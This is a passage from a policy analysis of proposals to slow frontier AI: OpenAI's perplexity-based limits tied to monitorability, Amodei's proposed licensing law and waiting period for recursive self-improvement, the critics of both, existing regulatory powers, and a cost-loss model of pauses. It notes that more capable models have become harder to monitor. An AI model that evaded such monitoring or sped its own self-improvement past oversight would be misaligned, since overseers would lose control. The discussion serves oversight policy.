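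| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Pachocki argues for perplexity because ordinary tests go out of date. GPT-2 would fail nearly every modern benchmark, and GPT-4 did so well on the old ones that they could no longer measure progress. Perplexity has remained useful. It also doesn't depend on how much of the research was automated, so it would reveal a sudden jump if AI began to discover better training methods. He thinks that could happen as early as 2027.

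But perplexity doesn't measure any specific ability. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He acknowledges three more weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity also misses improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. And because text is partly unpredictable, perplexity on the logarithmic scale has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement could mean a large gain in ability.

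OpenAI's figures already show the effect of leaving out later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In that time, OpenAI's models learned to reason and became much more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of this progress, which is a strong reason to combine perplexity with other tests, as OpenAI proposes.

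A regulator would also struggle to check the figures because they come from code that only OpenAI can see. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify them. An independent body could keep a secret collection of new text and test every company's model on it. The body would still have to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens, since a model that uses longer tokens has to predict more text at each step.

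On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a wider proposal. They want limits on how far AI can surpass people, and they would let developers go beyond each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The main test for the first limit would be monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI chose this test because its more capable models, such as Astra, have been harder to monitor.

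Pachocki gives one example of a suitable milestone, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But OpenAI hasn't named the perplexity at which companies should stop. Its proposal also doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*). Because the proposal gives no number, a company can support it without knowing whether it would ever have to stop.

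### Amodei's proposal: a law that can block models

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published a few hours before Altman and Brockman's statement, outlines a US law. The law would require companies to assess a new model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to tests by government agencies or licensed organizations, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

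The law would also have a qualified government agency set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. The agency could stop a company from training or using a model that crossed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no immediate danger. This resembles the first view's fixed thresholds, but with a regulator to enforce them.

A separate rule concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. If each model speeds up work on the next, people may not have time to understand one model before it has helped to create another. Amodei would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and would let the agency extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

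In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimates how much time these measures would gain. In the group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

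These median results are very uncertain and assume that a company applies the wait to every small improvement. If the rule covered only major new models, the delay would probably be shorter. The model also measures only the time gained. Anthropic says it used its pause to move staff into security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*). Those repairs could be worth more than a three-day delay.

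### Too weak, too strong or too convenient

Some critics want a much longer delay. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research than rely on a threshold that depends on judging each model. His colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield argue that regulators don't yet know how to judge a model's future dangers, so official approval could make a reckless company look safe.

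Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence* reports their argument and several others. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, says nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and to pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

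Critics on the other side object to the power the law would give a regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, calls the regulator a single point of failure. He complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies, which can afford many lawyers, to shape the rules and keep competitors out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that the law would bind only American companies while Chinese ones continued.

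The objection about China depends on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from US models and methods. If US companies held back their releases for six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of new models to learn from. Limits on research itself, such as Amodei's waiting period, would probably shrink the US lead without eliminating it. This makes a modest US slowdown look less risky, though that conclusion rests on an estimate of how much Chinese companies copy.

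Others doubt Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the AI industry shouldn't be its own regulator, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, agrees with much of the plan but says that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill. The October draft of that bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had supported blocking models that pose a "significant risk". If Anthropic now backs a bill with the stronger powers, Bullock's criticism will be much weaker.

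### Who can act now

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it. These powers apply to models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in the United States.

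US states have weaker tools. California's SB 53 allows fines but doesn't let the state block a model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mowshowitz warns on his blog, thezvi, that companies can satisfy such laws on paper. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Amodei welcomed it but warned that a single company could put the public at risk by abandoning its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

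The companies could agree on limits among themselves, but competition law may prevent this. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's briefing, explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an illegal agreement to restrict output or innovation. Existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Companies may therefore need Congress to permit shared limits, even if they don't want Congress to impose them.

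Government emergency plans only partly cover AI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended adding AI systems to the instructions federal agencies follow after a cyberattack. The UK's *National Risk Register* (2023) treated AI as a long-term risk and didn't set out an emergency scenario for it. Ordinary plans for cyberattacks and epidemics would still apply if someone used AI to cause one. They can help a hospital recover, but they don't necessarily give anyone the authority to make a developer shut down a model. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could speed up warnings between governments.

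### Is a pause worth its cost?

Under the cost-loss rule, a pause is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of pausing divided by the loss the pause avoids. Suppose a model might help criminals cause $100 billion of damage. A six-week pause would cost the developer $2 billion in sales and give it time to build safeguards that prevent half the damage. The developer should pause if the chance of the attack is above:

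$2 billion / $50 billion = 4%

Now suppose a rival will soon release a similar model without safeguards, and four-fifths of the attacks the pause would have prevented will happen anyway. The pause then avoids only $10 billion of damage, and the trigger rises to 20%. The fear of losing ground by stopping alone therefore justifies pausing less often, but it doesn't justify ruling out a pause altogether.

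The result changes again if the developer considers only its own money and courts would make it pay for a tenth of any damage. Without the rival, the pause would cost it $2 billion and save it $5 billion, so its trigger would be 40%. With the rival, the pause would still cost $2 billion but save it only $1 billion, so it would lose money by pausing even if the attack were certain.

A law that made both companies pause would bring the trigger back towards 4%. It might also reduce each company's losses, because customers would have no newer model to switch to. But if the delay also deprived users of $3 billion in benefits, such as faster medical research, the total public cost, including lost sales, would be $5 billion and the trigger would be 10%.

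At a trigger of 4%, up to 24 in 25 pauses would be false alarms, so a company that reviewed them one at a time would keep concluding that it had been too cautious. This is a good reason to write the rule down beforehand, if somebody can estimate the probability well enough to apply the rule.

### What would settle the dispute

Companies could publish each threshold before testing a model, then report the score, the decision and the reasons for any exception. If they often made exceptions and incidents followed, the case for binding rules would be stronger. If the exceptions were usually harmless and most incidents involved models below the thresholds, the evidence would favor case-by-case judgement. Outside evaluators would need to see decisions to release as well as decisions to pause, because companies rarely announce that they considered a pause and decided against it.

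The waiting period is easier to test. Anthropic could report how many serious problems it finds in each model during the 14 days, and how many it would otherwise have found only after the model had begun helping to build its successor. If serious problems kept turning up in the last few days, the wait would be too short.

If Chinese companies' progress slows after American companies hold back their models, ChinaTalk's argument will look stronger. If it doesn't slow, US companies that pause alone will lose more of their lead than ChinaTalk expects, and an agreement with China will matter more.
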